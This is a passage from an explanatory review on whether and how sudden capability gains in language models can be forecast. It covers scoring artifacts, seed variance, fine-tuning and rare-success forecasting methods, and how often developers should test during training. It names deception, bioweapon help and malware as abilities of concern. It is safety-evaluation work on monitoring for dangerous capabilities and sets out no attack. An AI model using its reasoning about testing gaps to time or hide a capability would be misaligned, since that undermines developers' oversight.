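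Howe's own search for a general signal gives reason to doubt all of these. In a collection of 466 grokking runs, a spectral probe that needed no labels seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice. On new runs it raised false alarms, and Howe found that it was mostly responding to the experimental changes made to training. A forecaster that combined several measures gave 10,400 steps' notice on ordinary runs but failed when Howe altered how the weights grew. Only a combination of signals chosen from knowledge of how grokking works in those networks held up.

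Forecasting an onset requires knowing which precursor to watch, and that knowledge is scarce. The successful language-model forecasts cover one ability, in two-layer models trained on synthetic languages, with a precursor that researchers had identified years earlier. Forecasting a second ability would be a stronger test than forecasting the first in more runs. One candidate is completing the sentence about Mary and John. The heads that copy the repeated name could be the precursor for the head that later suppresses it, if suppression turns out to depend on copying.

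## What follows for sudden capability gains in large models?

Previous-token heads are an early sign of an ability that is harmless and that nearly every language model acquires. Developers worry more about abilities that today's models lack but larger ones might have. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, name deception, help with biological weapons and writing malicious software. An ability that emerges only in larger models can have a different cause from one that appears suddenly within a single training run.

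### Why a jump between models need not be a jump in training

If a small, a medium and a large model learn an ability after 200,000, 150,000 and 100,000 steps respectively, and every run stops at step 143,000, as Pythia's do, only the large model will have learned it by the end. The other two will still be on the plateau, so a graph of final accuracy against size will show a jump. Baherwani and colleagues propose this kind of link between the two meanings of emergence, in which slow attention learning causes the delay. Training the unsuccessful small models for longer would test this.

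*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers, so longer training can't help a model with too few. On such a task, the jump in performance from a smaller model to a larger one comes from capacity, whether the larger model learns the task suddenly or gradually.

Large models may also see more data. Wei and colleagues point out that many early model families used the same number of training examples at every size. More recent families often don't. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained their models on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so a model twice as large got about twice the data and four times the computation.

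Wide gaps between model sizes can also make steady growth look sudden. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The last step is a thirteenfold increase in size, and the graph has no data points between those two sizes.

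Plotting ability against pretraining loss puts model size and training time on the same axis. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on at least 2.5 trillion tokens. On twelve benchmarks, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Four of the benchmarks had a threshold: the exam-question collections MMLU and C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on these four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

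The 1.5-billion-parameter model also reached the threshold, which is evidence against a fixed minimum size in this range. But loss doesn't fully predict ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities. Loss thresholds also don't carry over between model families, because loss depends on the tokenizer and training text.

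### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token, $\ell$, falls smoothly as models grow. If an answer has $K$ tokens and errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{all correct}) \approx e^{-K\ell}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} = K\,(1 - e^{-\ell}).$$

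In this example, the loss per token halves from each model to the next:

| Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of 5 | All 5 correct | All 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2% | 0.00001% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% | 14% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but a test of 20-token answers would show almost nothing for the first two models.

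Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models had some correct answers. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of these claims involved one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This figure is weaker evidence if most of the tasks use those scores anyway.

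Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

Some jumps also remain when performance is scored differently. Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and C-Eval, and it too began to rise only when the loss fell to about 2.2. Snell and colleagues found a similar threshold in the probabilities on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

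The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to smooth out apparent jumps in a model family called LaMDA, can mislead in the other direction. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25 per cent scores

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75,$$

and lower is better. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. It can halve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the threshold, but until then it was no better than 0.75. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have the same cause.

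A jump in probability shows a real change in the model, though not necessarily in its knowledge. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jumps on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. A model that knows the capital of France but can't connect it to the letter of the correct option will give that letter a low probability.

More recent tests have had mixed results. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues that mixed invented biographies into web text. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed sharply with model size and with the share of biographies, even when measured by loss. Sun and Wang, by contrast, compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Pooling so many model families could hide jumps that occur at a different model size in each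 family.

A smooth score is useful for forecasting only if researchers can use it to predict the result they care about. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks improved in models whose accuracy hadn't yet risen, but the improvement didn't show the model size at which accuracy would rise. Some dangerous abilities are all-or-nothing in practice, since a program meant to break into a computer either works or doesn't.

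### Two clusters of training runs

Graphs of ability against size usually show one training run per size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low.

As the models grew, the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose mostly gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high. A single run is often close to the most common result, so a graph with one run per model size can show a jump even though the chance of success has changed only a little.

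Suppose the chance of success is 0.2 for a small model, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.9 for a large one. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing "fail, fail, succeed" is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.36.$$

All the possible outcomes are:

| Small, medium, large | Chance | What the graph suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail, succeed | 36% | The ability appears at the large size |
| Fail, succeed, succeed | 36% | The ability appears at the medium size |
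| Succeed, succeed, succeed | 9% | Every size has the ability |
| Fail, fail, fail | 4% | No size has it |
| Any other order | 15% | A larger model has lost the ability |

Two teams with identical methods could therefore disagree about where the ability emerges. Repeating the small runs would resolve the disagreement. If each run has a 0.2 probability of success, 14 runs are needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If the probability is 0.5, five are needed.

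The runs still separated into clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of each answer, averaged over the test. Models with one layer never generalised to longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers and became the majority only at larger sizes.

Training hundreds of language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took two trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights. They then trained 80 versions of each on several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, some versions of the smaller model scored close to zero and others at least 25 per cent, while the larger model consistently scored about 25 per cent or more. Guessing among four options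 also gives 25 per cent, so the low and high scorers differed mainly in whether they gave a valid answer at all. The experiment shows that luck can decide whether a model relearns a format, but pretraining from scratch could behave differently.

Among the fifty Pythia runs, some that failed might just need more time. But the transformers trained on addition had already converged on their training data, so those that failed had probably settled on a rule that works only for shorter numbers. Zhao and colleagues saw a clearer case when they trained models to turn statements into questions. Some six-layer models learned the correct grammatical rule and scored 100 per cent on new kinds of sentence, while others applied a simpler rule based on word order and scored zero. A plateau account explains why a run learns late, but not why two finished runs follow different rules.

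### Forecasting from smaller models

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast an ability using only models that didn't yet have it. They found that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples shift it further. Let $L$ be a model's pretraining loss and $D$ the number of fine-tuning examples. They fitted

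$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max\bigl(E(D) - L,\; 0\bigr) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

Here $B$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, $E(D)$ is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and the remaining letters are constants to fit. To forecast how an ordinary model will perform without fine-tuning, they reduced $D$ to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

They fitted this law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested its forecasts on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models that had used about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a grammar test, it needed models that had used about half.

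These were forecasts of known results, and Snell and colleagues compared different forms of the law on the same four benchmarks, so it may do worse on a new one. They also made a forecast they couldn't check, for the APPS programming benchmark, where LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost no problems. The law put the threshold 0.15 nats below the largest model's loss, which corresponds to a model 4.6 times as large, with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). An error of 0.1 nats would therefore change the predicted size a great deal.

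Hu and colleagues instead looked for very rare successes in small models. If a model solves a problem once in 20,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts will almost certainly record a zero. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers until $r$ of them are correct, usually one or two, or until a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. When the loss on every token of the answer falls as the same power of model size $N$, the success rate should follow

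$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \ln(-\ln P) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N,$$

which is a straight line on suitable axes.

Using models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.987 per cent of a set of programming problems. It solved 5.990 per cent. Their forecast was less accurate for a task of naming films from emoji, where they predicted 0.31 per cent and the model scored 0.26 per cent. The extrapolation from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters is also short, covering an increase in computation of about 2.6 times.

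Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns in the prompt. On five of them, success rose faster and faster as models grew, instead of following the straight line. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes to measure. One proposed cause of such jumps is that a task takes several steps, but they proved that if each step follows the straight line, overall progress slows down because it comes to depend mostly on the hardest step. They suggest instead that larger models switch to a better internal circuit. The curve for two circuits fits the data better, but it also has more constants to adjust.

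Early pretraining gives a reason to take the idea seriously. Small models learning to compare countries first chose the one mentioned more often, and their progress with this rule did not predict when they would learn the correct one.

| Method | What it needs | How far ahead it worked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues | Training examples of the ability | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | Tested on four known thresholds |
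| Rare successes, Hu and colleagues | An automatic check and many samples | About 2.6 times | Misses accelerating abilities; unsuited to multiple choice |
| Loss threshold, Du and colleagues | A model that has already crossed it | Transfers between sizes in one family | Can't locate a threshold no model has reached |

Forecasts extend much further in scale when small models already have some of the ability. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) mentions a team that predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. The paper also points out that results from small models alone can't show that a trend will continue, so researchers have to check it at the larger scale.

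*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates even further, from 0.01 per cent of the target computation. Measures based on the probability of correct answers made five benchmarks more than 80 per cent predictable. But the paper was about choosing between training datasets, which is easier than predicting when an ability will appear, because a developer can learn which dataset is better without knowing when either model will gain the ability.

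### Testing one large run

Researchers have found precursors, or likely candidates, only for modest abilities such as copying repeated text and recognising grammatical sentences. They know of no comparable internal structure for deception or writing malicious software.

Developers can test the parts of a complex ability separately. Suppose a task has three independent steps, which a model completes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.001. It then completes the whole task 0.07 per cent of the time. If the next model completes the third step half the time, the overall rate rises 500-fold to 36 per cent. Testing only the whole task would give little warning of this jump. Testing each step would show that the third is the one to watch, provided developers have identified the steps correctly.

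A developer with one large run can't measure how much its result depends on luck. It can train many small models with different seeds, and it can measure several things at each checkpoint of the large one:

- the loss on correct answers, which may improve before accuracy does;
- the success rate over thousands of attempts, where a computer can check the answers;
- performance after fine-tuning on the ability of concern;
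- the loss on many kinds of text, where a sudden fall might reveal a change that nobody had thought to test for.

*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the prompts and grouping questions by difficulty before concluding that a jump is real.

How often to test depends on how early a warning can come. Suppose a forecast becomes possible once a run has used $1/h$ of the computation at which an ability appears, and the developer tests every time computation grows by a factor of $r$. In the worst case, a test falls just before the forecast becomes possible. By the next one, computation will have to grow only by a further factor of

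$$\frac{h}{r}$$

before the ability appears. With the shortest and longest horizons that Snell and colleagues found, the worst cases are:

| Test whenever computation grows by | Tests per tenfold increase | Growth left, $h = 1.9$ | Growth left, $h = 4.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | About 10 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 1.5 times | About 6 | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |
| 2 times | About 3 | None | 2.2 times |
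| 4 times | Fewer than 2 | None | 1.1 times |

Testing at every doubling could therefore miss the whole warning period for an ability like those in CommonsenseQA. The warning period from the precursor of induction heads is even shorter. The figures in the table are only a guide, because Snell and colleagues measured their horizons between models of different sizes, not within one large training run.

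The table assumes that the interval between tests is a ratio of computation. If tests are run at fixed times instead, the ratio shrinks during the run, because computation grows roughly in proportion to time. In a 20-week run with weekly tests, computation doubles between the first two tests but grows by only about 5 per cent between the last two. Weekly tests would easily miss the details of an early transition like the induction bump, but they would be frequent enough late in the run, when abilities that no earlier model had are more likely to appear.

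Forecasts made before training starts have a similar limit. If a new model will use ten times as much computation as the last one, a forecast horizon of 1.9 to 4.3 times the last model's computation covers only the first 19 to 43 per cent of the new run, and tests during training have to cover the rest.

A negative result can also go out of date after training ends. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on instructions at first seemed to help only models with about 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model, and a different training method made a 1.3-billion-parameter model better at following instructions than much larger ones. Asking a model to write out its reasoning also improved its answers, but only above a certain size. A model can therefore gain an ability long after pretraining, when someone finds a better way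 to prompt or fine-tune it. Developers who rely on an earlier negative result need to repeat the test when such methods improve, even if they haven't trained a new model.
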